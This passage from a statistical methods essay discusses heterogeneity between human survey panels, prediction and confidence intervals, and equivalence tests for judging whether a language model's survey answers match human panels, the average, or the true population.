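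### Nine opt-in samples

An earlier Pew Research Center study, *Evaluating Online Nonprobability Surveys* (Kennedy, Mercer and colleagues, 2016), includes more attitudes than Pew's 2021 comparison. It used the same 56-item questionnaire for nine opt-in samples of about 1,000 respondents each, from eight providers. Pew's own probability panel also answered most of the questions, but the calculations here leave it out. Weighted results had 95% margins of error between 3.5 and 5.2 points, so sampling error is larger than in the 2021 comparison, and small values of τ are hard to tell from zero.

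On some questions the samples agreed closely. In all nine, between 52% and 57% of respondents said that government should do more to solve problems. That spread is no larger than sampling error alone would produce, so the estimate of τ is zero. The samples agreed less within subgroups. Among Republicans, 64% in one sample and 82% in another took the opposite view, that government was doing too many things. A claim that a model matches Republicans on this question would need its own estimate of τ.

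A single unusual sample can also account for nearly all of the heterogeneity. In eight of the samples, between 54% and 60% of respondents knew that antibiotics do not kill viruses. In the ninth, sample E, 74% did. τ is about 6 points with sample E and little more than 1 without it. Sample E also had the fewest daily smokers and the least interest in NASCAR races. A normal distribution describes such a set badly, because the prediction interval extends equally far in both directions even though one sample is far above the others and none is far below.

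Kennedy and colleagues found no clear pattern in which types of question vary most between panels, apart from somewhat less variation where nearly everyone or almost no one gives a particular answer. Both attitudes and behaviours appeared among the most and least consistent items. A τ measured on one question is therefore weak evidence about τ on another.

The study also shows how adjusting samples can make panels look more alike than they are. The provider of sample I selected or weighted people on political party, ideology, political interest, voter registration and internet use. Adjusting a sample to match a known figure partly determines the sample's result on that question. If all providers adjusted to the same figure, τ would be close to zero on that item but might still be large on all the others.

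The differences between providers may also partly reflect timing. Respondents in six of the nine samples answered in February and March 2015, and those in the other three answered between August and October. Each provider supplied only one or two samples, and Kennedy and colleagues note that they had no measure of how consistent repeated surveys from one source would be. This matters little for predicting the next survey, which will also take place at a particular time, but it is a reason not to treat τ as a fixed property of the companies.

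Two more recent comparisons support the general finding but don't give a τ. In 2023 Gallup, another polling company, surveyed about 1,000 American adults from each of six opt-in providers and checked 24 answers against benchmarks. Raynes and Marlar report in *Data Quality Issues With Opt-In Panels* that two panels were further from most benchmarks than the rest and one was closer. The two less accurate panels also had the most careless respondents under all 20 detection methods. Weighting made the panels' demographics nearly identical (the share of women ranged from 49.8% to 51.3%), but the differences in accuracy remained. Matching panels on age and gender therefore doesn't guarantee that τ is small.

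*Representativeness and Response Validity Across Nine Opt-In Online Samples* compared nine sources, totaling 13,053 respondents, and found that they varied substantially in attentiveness, honesty and how well they represented people's attitudes. Sources with demographic quotas were more representative but often had less careful respondents. Two attention checks early in a survey improved the quality of answers without making the samples less representative. If that holds generally, researchers could reduce some of the differences between panels by applying the same checks to all of them. Mercer and Lau are less hopeful and cite earlier studies in which such checks failed to identify people who answer without regard to the truth.

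### Error that all the panels share

Reports on survey quality usually give the average error against a benchmark, and it is tempting to use this figure as τ. The two measure different things. If $b$ is the correct value for the target population, the error of panel $i$ has three parts:

$$y_i - b = (\mu - b) + (\theta_i - \mu) + e_i$$

The term $\mu - b$ is the error that all the panels share. Only $\theta_i - \mu$, panel $i$'s distance from the average over panels, contributes to $\tau$.

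The three probability panels in the turnout comparison agree almost perfectly, but all of them are wrong by about eight points. A researcher who had only these panels would estimate a τ close to zero and would not detect the error unless she checked the official count.

The nine samples from 2015 show that shared error and heterogeneity can occur in any combination. In the following table, τ takes account of the margins of error that Kennedy and colleagues give.

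| Question | Benchmark | Range over nine samples | Shared error (estimate) | τ (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteered in the past year | 25% | 38% to 57% | +22 points | 6 points |
| In excellent or very good health | 61% | 41% to 50% | −14 points | 2 points |
| Smokes every day | 13% | 7% to 26% | +5 points | 6 points |
| Government should do more | None | 52% to 57% | Unknown | 0 points |

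Volunteering and daily smoking have about the same τ, but the shared error is more than four times as large for volunteering, probably because people who agree to take surveys are also more willing to volunteer, which affects every provider. On health, the samples are fairly close to each other, but none is within ten points of the benchmark. Some of that gap may come from errors in the benchmark. Kennedy and colleagues point out that government surveys can contain errors too, because people sometimes present themselves more favourably when an interviewer is present.

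The question about government has no benchmark, as is usual for attitude questions. The close agreement among the nine samples shows that τ is small, but it provides no evidence about the shared error. Adding more panels that recruited people in the same way wouldn't provide any either.

Average errors would also exaggerate the differences between panels, because opt-in samples tended to be wrong in the same direction. This was partly because all of them contained people who say yes to everything. Across the 28 benchmarks in the 2021 study, the opt-in samples missed by an average of 5.8 points, but their median τ was about 1.9. The comparison is approximate because the 5.8 covers every answer category.

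### Answer levels and experimental effects

So far we have compared how high or low answers are, but some researchers claim instead that a model reproduces an experimental effect. They might ask half of the people about an action that harms one person and the other half about an action that harms five, then check whether the model's average answer changes by the same amount as the people's.

Panels will probably agree more closely on such a difference than on the ratings themselves. If one provider's members are three points more lenient about everything, their ratings of both versions of the question rise by three points and the difference stays the same. The effect can vary between panels only if they differ in a characteristic that changes how people respond to the number of victims. There was a similar pattern in the samples from 2015. For 48 of 66 pairs of interests, all ten samples,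 including Pew's own panel, agreed on which interest was more popular, though the percentages often differed. For example, 8% of people in one sample were interested in NASCAR, compared with 21% in another.

The best evidence on effects comes from projects in which many laboratories run the same experiment on their own participants. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates*, reanalysed 70 meta-analyses from 13 such projects in psychology. Their main measure is the heterogeneity factor

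$$H = \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2 + s^2}{s^2}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - I^2}}$$

H is the number by which a study's standard error must be multiplied to include the differences between populations. An H of 1 means no heterogeneity. In the eight-panel example H is 3.5, and merging the data files understates the standard error of the average by the same factor.

The median H across the 70 meta-analyses was 1.08, corresponding to an I² of only 0.14. H was exactly 1 in 19 of them and exceeded 2 in only four, with a maximum of 3.91. Holzmeister and colleagues could express τ in units of Cohen's d, the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation of individual answers, for 46 of the meta-analyses. The median τ was 0.06 and the highest was 0.69. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because the usual methods set negative estimates of τ² to zero but don't correct chance overestimates.

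Small values of H don't by themselves show that populations agree better on effects than on levels, because H compares τ with sampling error, and effects have more sampling error. The mean of 400 people has a standard error of 0.05 standard deviations. If the same 400 are split evenly between two conditions, the standard error of the difference is 0.10, so the same τ gives a smaller H. In absolute terms, the median τ of 0.06 for effects is not far below the 0.075 from the American survey samples. But this comparison probably understates how much better populations agree on effects, because Mercer and Lau's samples all aimed to represent one national population and the laboratories' samples did not. If the laboratories had compared average ratings, their differences might well have been much larger than 0.075.

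Results varied more when the experiment changed than when the participants did. In 11 meta-analyses that held the population constant and varied the study's design, Holzmeister and colleagues found a median τ of 0.23. An interval computed from panels that all answered one version of a question is therefore of little use for predicting results with another version.

In *Measuring population heterogeneity requires heterogeneous populations*, Krefeld-Schwalb, Hua and Johnson (2025) object to the estimate for populations. They argue that any judgment about population heterogeneity depends on the sampling frame, the set of people from whom the samples come. If the laboratories recruit similar people, a small τ shows only that similar people respond similarly. They cite experiments by Krefeld-Schwalb and others on deliberately varied samples, where estimates of H ranged from 1.7 to 9.6.

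In *Reply to Krefeld-Schwalb et al*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) largely accepted the theoretical point. They agreed that heterogeneity could be greater outside the wealthy Western countries where most of the laboratories were. But they disputed the numbers, because some of the high estimates came from comparisons of only two samples and the objection had left out a fifth experiment, whose effect did not vary. In their reanalysis, H lay between 1.0 and 3.2, and between 1.0 and 1.6 after they excluded inattentive participants.

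The evidence from both sides supports the conclusion that attentive people from similar sources tend to show similar effects, but it doesn't settle how much effects vary across humanity. Excluding inattentive participants also lowered H, which fits the survey comparisons, where careless answers accounted for some of the disagreement between providers. A researcher who pools eight American online panels can use their τ to predict results from a ninth panel of the same kind, but she has no basis for using it to predict results from a sample of farmers in Kenya, whether her claim is about a level or an effect.

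### Widths to expect

The final table uses these values of τ for eight panels of 400 people, whose individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25 on the 100-point scale. The τ values for levels come from the 28 benchmarks in the 2021 study, and those for effects come from the multi-laboratory projects. For an effect, half of each panel answers each version of the question, so the standard error within a panel is 2.5 points, compared with 1.25 for a level. The confidence and prediction intervals use the formulas from the eight-panel example, and the prediction interval is for a new panel's true mean or true effect.

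With a typical τ, the prediction interval for a level extends five points to each side, less than half as far as in the eight-panel example. Model B, seven points above the human average, would then be outside both intervals, but it would be just inside the prediction interval if τ were at the upper quartile of the benchmarks. For a typical effect, the prediction interval is less than twice as wide as the confidence interval, mainly because sampling error makes up more of the confidence interval's width.

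| Claim about | Source of τ | τ in points | I² | Confidence interval | Prediction interval | Ratio of widths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | Lower quartile of benchmarks | 1.5 | 0.59 | ± 1.6 | ± 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Level | Median benchmark | 1.9 | 0.69 | ± 1.9 | ± 5.0 | 2.6 |
| Level | Upper quartile of benchmarks | 2.8 | 0.83 | ± 2.5 | ± 7.2 | 2.9 |
| Level | Eight-panel example | 4.2 | 0.92 | ± 3.7 | ± 11.0 | 3.0 |
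| Effect | No heterogeneity, as estimated in 19 of 70 meta-analyses | 0 | 0 | ± 2.1 | ± 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Effect | Median of 46 meta-analyses | 1.5 | 0.26 | ± 2.4 | ± 4.5 | 1.8 |

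## Which interval should a matching claim be tested against?

Replication researchers also have to decide whether two results agree, and their answer depends heavily on the method. One large project repeated published psychology experiments once each. According to *Large Scale Replication Projects in Contemporary Psychological Research* (2017), 36% of the replications were statistically significant, and 47% of the original effects were inside the replication's 95% confidence interval. *What Should Researchers Expect When They Replicate Studies?* (2016) found that 77% of the replication effects were inside a 95% prediction interval calculated from the original. *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility* reports that only 16% of such projects used a single measure of agreement, and that one used 12.

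The statement that a model matches people can likewise make three different claims, each with its own test.

| Claim | What it says | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Average claim | The model's answer is close to the average over panels, μ | An equivalence test with a margin fixed in advance |
| Panel claim | The model's answer would be unremarkable for one more human panel | The prediction interval |
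| Population claim | The model's answer is close to the one the target population would give | A comparison with a benchmark, or with a sample that does not share the panels' errors |

A researcher who wants to replace a pooled survey estimate with a model's answer needs the average claim. Someone who would otherwise buy one more online sample might need only the panel claim. A ministry that wants to know what the country thinks needs the population claim.

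### How often human panels fail the confidence-interval test

A common shortcut is to say that the model matches people if its answer falls inside the confidence interval for the average. In the eight-panel example, four of the human panels would fail this test, because their observed means lie outside the interval of 55.3 to 62.7.

Those eight panels helped to determine the interval, so a fairer trial uses a ninth. Suppose that $k$ panels of equal size have an average of $\bar y$ and a standard deviation of $S$, and that a new panel of the same size has an observed mean of $y_{\text{new}}$. The textbook prediction interval for an observed mean relies on the fact that

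$$T = \frac{y_{\text{new}} - \bar y}{S\sqrt{1 + 1/k}}$$

follows a t-distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom. The new panel is inside the confidence interval if it lies within $t_{k-1}S/\sqrt{k}$ of the average. Dividing that distance by $S\sqrt{1 + 1/k}$ turns the condition into

$$|T| < \frac{t_{k-1}}{\sqrt{k+1}}$$

For eight panels, the limit is 2.365/3 = 0.788, and a t-distributed quantity with 7 degrees of freedom has a 54% chance of falling between −0.788 and 0.788.

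| Panels behind the interval | Multiplier | Limit for T | New human panels inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.776 | 1.133 | 68% |
| 8 | 2.365 | 0.788 | 54% |
| 20 | 2.093 | 0.457 | 35% |
| 80 | 1.990 | 0.221 | 17% |

(The 62% given earlier for panels' true means assumed that the estimated average was exactly right, and it left out the new panel's sampling error.)

The share of human panels that fail does not depend on τ. When panels disagree more, a new panel's possible results spread out, but the confidence interval widens in the same proportion. The failure rate depends only on the number of panels. Going from 5 panels to 20 gives a researcher better data but raises the rate from 32% to 65%.

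The figure of about 83% for a single study comes from the same calculation. With one earlier study and a known standard deviation, the limit is 1.96/√2 = 1.386, and a standard normal variable falls within that limit 83.4% of the time. Cumming (2006), in *Understanding Replication*, gives this figure as the average share of replication means that a 95% confidence interval captures. The distribution of these shares is skewed, as Cumming and Maillardet described in 2005. The median interval captures 89.6% of replication means, but the 5% of intervals that miss the population mean each capture less than half.

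The problem also arises with two studies of unequal size. *Evaluation of replication success* (van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás, 2026) calculates how several tests perform under conditions taken from a project that repeated 274 effects from the social sciences. Even when the original study and the replication had the same true effect, the replication's confidence interval often missed the original result. The replication was usually the larger study, so its interval was narrow, while the original result varied more. Most of the original results were also statistically significant, which tends to exaggerate small effects. Van Aert and colleagues concluded that researchers should not use the confidence interval to judge whether a replication succeeded.

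The confidence interval is also a poor test of the average claim. With 80 panels and the same τ as the eight, the interval would extend only 1.0 point to either side of the average and would exclude model A, which is two points away. With five panels, it would extend 5.5 points and include a model at 64. A researcher with 80 panels would know much more about μ than one with five, but she would reject model A while the other accepted a model farther from the average.

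### Testing closeness to the average

An answer inside the confidence interval shows only that the data do not rule out equality. In *Replication of "null results"*, Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2023) examined replication projects that counted two non-significant results as a success. They point out that researchers can almost always get this result with small enough samples. Among other remedies, they propose an equivalence test, which requires evidence that the difference is small.

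The usual version consists of two one-sided tests. Let $d$ be the difference between the model's answer and μ, and let Δ be the equivalence margin. The researcher tests two hypotheses:

$$H_{01}: d \le -\Delta \qquad \text{and} \qquad H_{02}: d \ge \Delta$$

A researcher may claim equivalence only if she rejects the null hypotheses of both one-sided tests at the 5% level. This amounts to checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −Δ and Δ. The interval is 90% because each test allows a 5% error in its own direction. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) used this rule to compare model-written exam questions with real ones.

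Model A averages 61, which is 2.0 points above the average over the eight panels. The standard error of the human average is 1.56. Suppose that the model's answer has a standard error of 0.5. Then

$$SE(\hat d) = \sqrt{1.56^2 + 0.5^2} = 1.64$$

$$2.0 \pm 1.895 \times 1.64 = -1.1 \text{ to } 5.1$$

The multiplier comes from the t-distribution with 7 degrees of freedom. This choice is slightly cautious because it treats the model's standard error as equally uncertain as the human one, but a less cautious choice would still put the upper limit just above 5. Model A therefore fails with a margin of 5 points and passes with a margin of 6.

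Failing with a margin of 5 doesn't show that model A is more than five points away. The interval also contains zero, so the data support neither a difference nor equivalence. Van Aert and colleagues describe the correspondence test, which combines an equivalence test with an ordinary test for a difference. Under that test, this result would be indeterminate. If a ninth panel had left the average and the spread unchanged, the upper limit would have fallen to 4.9 and model A would have passed.

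With a result this close, a researcher who chose the margin after seeing the data could reach either conclusion. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), for example, reduced that freedom by fixing a margin of 5 percentage points for differences between models and also reporting results for margins of 3 and 7. The reason for using 5 points was that the gap between the better and worse groups of models was 30 to 48 points.

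The exam-question study used a margin of 0.2 standard deviations, which would be 5 points on the rating scale here. According to *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research*, 0.1 would have required impractically large samples, and 0.3 would have been too lenient. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) suggests a much stricter margin of 0.01 for answers on a scale from 0 to 1, or one point out of 100. No model could pass that test against the eight panels, because the 90% interval would extend 3.1 points to either side even if the model's answer were exactly 59.0.

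A sensible margin depends on how people will use the answer. If a five-point error would change a decision, a margin of six points is too wide, even if eight panels are too few for a stricter test.

An equivalence test also needs a standard error that includes the differences between panels. The standard error for the merged data files, 0.44, leaves them out. Using 0.44 would give an interval for the difference of 0.9 to 3.1, and model A would pass with a margin of only 4 points.

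### The model's own error

The model's standard error can decide whether the matching claim passes, even when it is much smaller than the human standard error of 1.56. Suppose researchers put the question to model A in 16 wordings, with many runs of each, and the 16 averages have a standard deviation of 2 points. The model's standard error is then 2/√16 = 0.5.

A second team runs one wording 100 times. Its answers have a standard deviation of 1 point, so it reports a standard error of 0.1. If its average is also 61, its 90% interval for the difference ends at 4.96, and model A passes with a margin of 5. The second team knows less about the model than the first but gets a more favourable result, because with only one wording it can't measure how much the answer depends on wording. Running the same prompt again doesn't add that information, just as adding respondents to a single panel doesn't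 show how much panels differ.

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* advises researchers to vary their prompts deliberately and to record the wording, model version and settings. A standard error calculated over wordings is limited because researchers choose the wordings themselves and may choose similar ones.

A matching claim should also name the model version that the researchers tested, because it applies only to that version. If a company updates the model and the answer moves by three points, the earlier standard error does not account for that change.

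### What the prediction interval lets through

To test the panel claim, researchers check whether the model's answer lies inside the prediction interval for a new panel's true mean, which runs from 48.0 to 70.0 in the eight-panel example. Including the model's error of 0.5 widens the interval only slightly, to 47.9–70.1. If the assumptions hold, this procedure excludes only about 5% of new panels' true means, whereas the confidence interval often excludes them.

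This prediction interval is wider than the one replication researchers usually compute. In *Prediction Interval*, for example, the interval for a replication allows only for sampling error. Calculated from a single panel of 400, that interval would extend 3.5 points on either side of the panel's mean. With τ at 4.23, it would contain the observed mean of a panel of 400 from another provider only about 42% of the time.

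*Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* acknowledges that ignoring heterogeneity typically leads to underestimates of how often studies replicate. The paper repeated its analysis with an assumed heterogeneity of 0.21 standard deviations, taken from other projects. The conclusions barely changed, probably because sampling error was much larger than the heterogeneity. Large surveys have less sampling error, so the same assumption could matter much more for them.

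The main objection to the prediction interval is that it is easier to pass when people disagree more. A program that ignores the question and always answers 50, the middle of the scale, would be nine points below the human average and lower than all eight panels, yet it would fall inside the interval from 48.0 to 70.0. This would happen often, because if μ were 59 and τ were 4.23, the prediction interval from eight new panels would contain 50 roughly two-thirds of the time. With the more typical τ of 1.9, the interval would run from about 54 to 64 and the program would fail.

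A p-value gives more detail than a pass or fail. *Eleven years of student replication projects* reports one called p-original, the probability of a replication result at least as extreme as the observed one if the two studies were statistically consistent. In the eight-panel example, the corresponding probabilities for a new panel's true mean are 0.67 for model A, 0.17 for model B, 0.02 for model C and 0.09 for the program. The program looks worse than model B but still passes at the usual 5% level. The 0.09 is not the probability that the program resembles people.

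Setting the margin of an equivalence test from human disagreement can cause a similar problem. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o-mini could take the place of one human annotator in a group. The study replaced each person in turn with the model and measured the group's agreement by Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The margin was a fraction of the difference in α between two separate groups of people, so the test could be looser when people were less consistent. The model passed on rating films and failed on judging the truth of political statements.

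As a control, He and colleagues also replaced people with random labels. For the films, this lowered α from 0.199 to 0.164, more than the margin of 0.025. For the political statements, α among the people was only 0.098, and random labels lowered it to 0.090, well within the margin of 0.034. The random labels still failed the test on the political statements, but with a p-value of 0.09 they came closer to passing than the model, whose p-value was 0.16.

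A single bad panel can make the prediction interval much wider. Suppose we add a ninth panel to the eight, and just over a quarter of its members drag the slider to 100 without reading the question. If the remaining members average 59, the panel averages about 70. If its standard error is the same as the other panels', the prediction interval widens to between 46.8 and 73.7. Those unread answers would put Model C, at 73, inside the interval, so it would count as matching a human panel.

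The 95% describes how often the procedure accepts human panels and doesn't limit how often it accepts something else. Van Aert and colleagues found that when the original study had only 97 participants, a prediction interval could accept a replication with a different true effect, even if the replication had 10,000 participants. With so little information, failing to detect a difference is weak evidence of agreement.

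### Making the interval harder to pass

Researchers can exclude careless panels by setting rules before they see the ratings, such as a minimum score on attention checks. For medical trials, Riley and colleagues similarly consider a prediction interval most appropriate when the studies have a low risk of bias, because otherwise the interval also includes variation that the biases cause.

The rules for excluding panels must not depend on the panels' answers. If a researcher dropped the panels at 52 and 65 for being extreme, the remaining six would give a prediction interval of 50.3 to 68.1. The program that always answers 50 would then fail, but the interval would no longer have its stated coverage, because the researcher would have removed real disagreement along with any errors.

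A second option is to explain some of the differences between panels. Meta-regression does this by letting the average depend on known characteristics, such as how a provider recruits its members. *Precision Mental Health* (2025), which concerns treatments for depression, gives a prediction interval for a particular set of characteristics $x$:

$$\hat\mu(x) \pm t_{k-2}\sqrt{\hat\tau^2(x) + SE(\hat\mu(x))^2}$$

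*Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (2026) takes a similar approach and shifts the interval to fit the characteristics of each replication.

Suppose the four lowest panels in the example (52, 55, 57 and 58) had recruited people at random addresses, while the four highest (60, 61, 64 and 65) had let people sign themselves up. The group averages are 55.5 and 62.5, and the estimate of τ falls from 4.23 across all eight panels to 2.18 within groups. The formula then gives an interval of 49.3 to 61.7 for a new random-address panel and 56.3 to 68.7 for a new sign-up panel. Each interval is a little over 12 points wide, compared with 22 before.

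The claim about panels also becomes more specific. Model B, at 66, is within the range expected for another panel of people who signed themselves up, but outside the range for a panel recruited at random addresses. The program that always answers 50 is within only the second range, and by less than a point.

There are 35 ways to divide eight panels into two groups of four, and this split separates the panels best. A researcher who tried enough characteristics might find one that separated them nearly as well by chance, so she would have to name the characteristic beforehand. Riley and colleagues warn that there are often too few studies to examine heterogeneity reliably, and that some of it usually remains unexplained.

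The researcher should report the width of the interval along with whether the model falls inside it. "Model B lies inside a prediction interval that covers 22 of the scale's 100 points" is much less impressive than "model B is indistinguishable from a human panel". *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* compared forecasting methods on both the width and the coverage of their prediction intervals. Coverage alone is easy to achieve, since an interval from 0 to 100 would contain every panel.

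If researchers fixed a maximum interval width in advance, like the 10% in the review of breathlessness, a model could not pass just because the interval was very wide. It would take even less work to report whether a program that always gives the middle answer also passes.

### Can a model count as another panel?

The prediction interval assumes that the new panel is exchangeable with the old ones. IntHout and colleagues restrict their conclusions to settings similar to those already studied. A ninth sample from another online provider may meet that condition, but a language model does not. It was not recruited as a panel is, its training text may include published results on the same question, and its answers barely vary from run to run. Anyone who knows this could expect it to behave differently from a panel, even without knowing whether its answer would be higher or lower.

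*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* provides experimental evidence for such a difference. It compared ratings of 30 moral scenarios with ratings of versions in which a small change of wording altered the meaning. People rated a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners at 2.6 on a scale from −4 to 4. When the prisoners were "rightfully convicted", the rating fell to −1.35. GPT-4o-mini rated the two versions 3.86 and 3.81. Across all the scenarios, its correlation with the human ratings was 0.99 for the original wording and 0.53 for the changed wording.

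The study also tested whether one regression line could predict both the people's and the models' new ratings from the old ones. Separate lines fitted significantly better for Llama-3.1 70b and for CENTAUR, a version of Llama trained further on data from psychology experiments. These are older models, and newer ones may handle such changes better. But the result shows that a model's answers can match people's on one set of questions and differ considerably from theirs when the questions are slightly revised. If the model were equivalent to another panel of people, we would expect the revisions to affect its answers much as they affect people's.

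Researchers can still compare the model's answer with the prediction interval without treating the model as a draw from the distribution. They then make the more modest claim that the model's answer is no further from the human average than a new panel's might plausibly be. This claim requires the human panels to be exchangeable with one another, but needs no assumption about the model.

A three-kilogram bag of flour, for example, is within doctors' reference range for birthweight, but that gives no reason to expect it to resemble a baby in any other respect. Similarly, a human panel could give model B's answer of 66, but that is no reason to expect the model's next answer to be one a panel could give. We would have reason to expect this of another human panel, because it consists of people answering under similar conditions.

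### When all the panels err in the same direction

Neither a confidence interval nor a prediction interval is enough to test the claim that a model matches the population, because both centre on the average over panels and so include any error the panels share. For example, a model that gave the official figure for turnout in 2020 would have differed from all three of Pew's probability panels by about eight points.

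More respondents can make this error harder to notice. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared surveys with official counts of American adults who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. By May 2021, a Facebook survey with about 250,000 responses a week was 17 percentage points too high, and a Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses per wave was 14 points too high. Both had tiny margins of error. A third survey, with about 1,000 responses per wave but more careful recruitment, was off by 4.2 points, and its confidence intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves.

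Bradley and colleagues express the error of an unweighted survey as a product:

$$\bar Y_n - \bar Y_N = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}} \times \sigma$$

The left side is the sample mean minus the population mean, where $n$ is the number of respondents and $N$ is the population size. On the right, σ is the standard deviation of the answers in the population, and ρ is the correlation between a person's answer and whether the survey recorded it.

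There were about 255 million American adults, so with 250,000 responses the middle term is roughly 32. For a yes-or-no question σ is about 0.5, so a correlation of only 0.01 produces an error of 16 percentage points. For estimating vaccination in April 2021, the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a simple random sample of fewer than 10 people.

A model that repeated the average of the two large surveys would have matched the human data well even though that average was about 15 points wrong, and a model that gave the correct figure would have matched the data poorly.

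Researchers can test the population claim directly only if they have a trustworthy benchmark, which rarely exists for moral judgments. Without one, they can check how a plausible shared error would change the result. Suppose the panels in the example might all be up to five points too high or too low. The interval for model A's difference from the population would then widen from [−1.1, 5.1] to [−6.1, 10.1], and the model would need a margin of more than 10 points to pass.

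The ranking of the models could also change. If the population's true average were 54, the program that always answers 50 would be four points away and model A would be seven points away. If the true average were 64, model B would be the closest, at two points away.

### Verdicts on the three models

The following table assumes that models B and C also have a standard error of 0.5. The fixed program has no error of its own.

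| Answer | 90% interval for the difference from μ | Average claim, margin of 5 | Average claim, margin of 6 | Panel claim | Population claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, 61 | −1.1 to 5.1 | Undecided | Supported | Passes | Unknown |
| Model B, 66 | 3.9 to 10.1 | Fails | Fails | Passes | Unknown |
| Model C, 73 | 10.9 to 17.1 | Fails | Fails | Fails | Unknown |
| Program, always 50 | −12.0 to −6.0 | Fails | Fails | Passes | Unknown |

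Model A has the best case for matching the human average, but only if the researchers chose a margin of 6 points beforehand. Its answer would also be ordinary for a human panel.

Model B does not match the average, because the interval for its difference excludes zero. The interval does not show whether the difference is larger than 5 points. The model passes as a possible human panel, but only because the panels disagree with each other unusually strongly. The program that always answers 50 passes the same test, so passing is no evidence that model B understood the question.

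Model C clearly fails both tests. It could still be right about the population if all eight panels were about 14 points too low. That would be a very large shared error, though Pew's opt-in samples overstated volunteering by even more.

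## How many human panels does a trustworthy prediction interval need?

Every verdict on the three models used a τ of 4.23, estimated from only eight panel means. A 95% confidence interval for τ, calculated from the same means, runs from 2.6 to 8.9. Chance variation in the estimate of τ has little effect on the average of 59 but a large effect on the prediction interval, whose width is nearly proportional to τ. With fewer panels, the uncertainty grows quickly, and the estimate can be zero even when the panels really differ.

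### Four panels that happen to agree

Suppose a researcher has only four panels of 400 people, with means of 58, 58, 60 and 60. Their average is 59.0 and their variance is 1.33. Sampling error alone would produce a variance of 1.56, so subtracting it gives a negative number, which the usual methods replace with zero. The Higgins formula then has almost nothing left to work with:

$$59.0 \pm 4.303\sqrt{0 + \tfrac{1.56}{4}} = 56.3 \text{ to } 61.7$$

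The confidence interval, calculated from the same standard error with three degrees of freedom, runs from 57.0 to 61.0. The prediction interval is wider only because the Higgins formula uses a multiplier based on two degrees of freedom. With the same multiplier, the two intervals would be identical, as they would be if every provider in the country had the same true mean.

Four means are far too few to support that conclusion. The 95% confidence interval for τ runs from 0 to 4.1, so the data are compatible with almost as much disagreement between panels as in the eight-panel example. If τ were 4.1 and the estimated average were right, only about half of all panels would have true means between 56.3 and 61.7.

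The estimate of τ is also often zero when panels differ by a typical amount. If τ is 1.9, the median from the benchmark comparison converted to this scale, four panels of 400 would give an estimate of zero about 18% of the time, and eight panels about 5% of the time. If τ is 4.23, the chance is 3% for four panels and less than 0.1% for eight.

Medical reviews often face this problem. According to Cochrane training slides, a study of 57,397 Cochrane meta-analyses found that heterogeneity is larger than people generally assume but goes undetected, especially when there are few studies. The slides add that both the DerSimonian–Laird method and restricted maximum likelihood tend to underestimate it in very small meta-analyses. Noma and Schwarzer give an example with six comparisons of blood-thinning drugs against a placebo or another control for preventing strokes. The estimate of τ² was zero,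 but its confidence interval extended to 0.667, a very large variance for log odds ratios.

### Ways to allow for an uncertain τ

The larger multiplier in the Higgins formula is a crude correction for uncertainty about τ, because it depends only on the number of panels. It widens the interval by the same factor whether the estimate of τ is good or bad, and when the estimate is zero, the interval has very little width to multiply.

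Partlett and Riley (2017), in *Random effects meta‐analysis*, studied four variants of the prediction interval. All four estimate τ by restricted maximum likelihood but calculate the standard error of the average differently. The best known uses the Hartung–Knapp standard error, which reflects how far the observed results scatter. The Kenward–Roger variant also changes the degrees of freedom. These refinements matter when studies differ in size. With equal panels and a positive estimate of τ, the Hartung–Knapp variant is the same as the Higgins formula. For the four panels, the Hartung–Knapp interval is slightly narrower, at 56.5 to 61.5, because the means scatter less than sampling error would predict.

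In *Methods to calculate uncertainty in the estimated overall effect size*, Veroniki, Jackson and colleagues (2018) prefer to base the multiplier on $k-1$ degrees of freedom, rather than the $k-2$ of Higgins and colleagues, so that the confidence and prediction intervals coincide whenever the estimate of τ is zero. But an estimate of zero does not establish that τ is zero. For the four panels, using $k-1$ would narrow the prediction interval to 57.0 to 61.0.

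A more direct remedy is to use many plausible values of τ instead of one. Nagashima, Noma and Furukawa (2019), in *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis*, do this with a confidence distribution, which contains the limits of the confidence intervals for τ² at every level and requires no prior. Their bootstrap method repeatedly draws a τ² from this distribution, a standard normal number $z$ and a number $t$ from the t-distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom. Each round gives a possible true mean for a new panel,

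$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \hat\mu + z\,\tau - t\,SE(\hat\mu)$$

where the first and last terms are recalculated for the τ drawn in that round. The limits that cut off the lowest and highest 2.5% of the results form the prediction interval.

In three sets of studies, the bootstrap intervals were 11% to 31% wider than those from the Higgins formula. One set was the antidepressant trials in fibromyalgia, for which Riley and colleagues had reported a prediction interval whose upper end was just below zero. The bootstrap interval ran from −0.89 to 0.02, so it no longer ruled out a setting where the drugs have no effect.

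Noma and Schwarzer's method uses the same confidence distribution but lets each drawn τ also determine how uncertain the average is. In terms of panels, it works as follows:

1. Calculate Cochran's Q from the observed means.
2. For each candidate value $t$ of τ², calculate $H(t)$, the probability that Q would exceed its observed value if τ² were $t$. This function is the confidence distribution.
3. Draw a random number between 0 and 1, and take the smallest $t$ for which $H(t)$ is at least that large. If $H(0)$ is already large enough, the draw is zero.
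4. Weight the panels by $1/(s_i^2 + t)$, calculate their weighted average, and draw a value of μ from a normal distribution around it with variance $1/\sum 1/(s_i^2 + t)$.
5. Draw a new panel's true mean from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance $t$.
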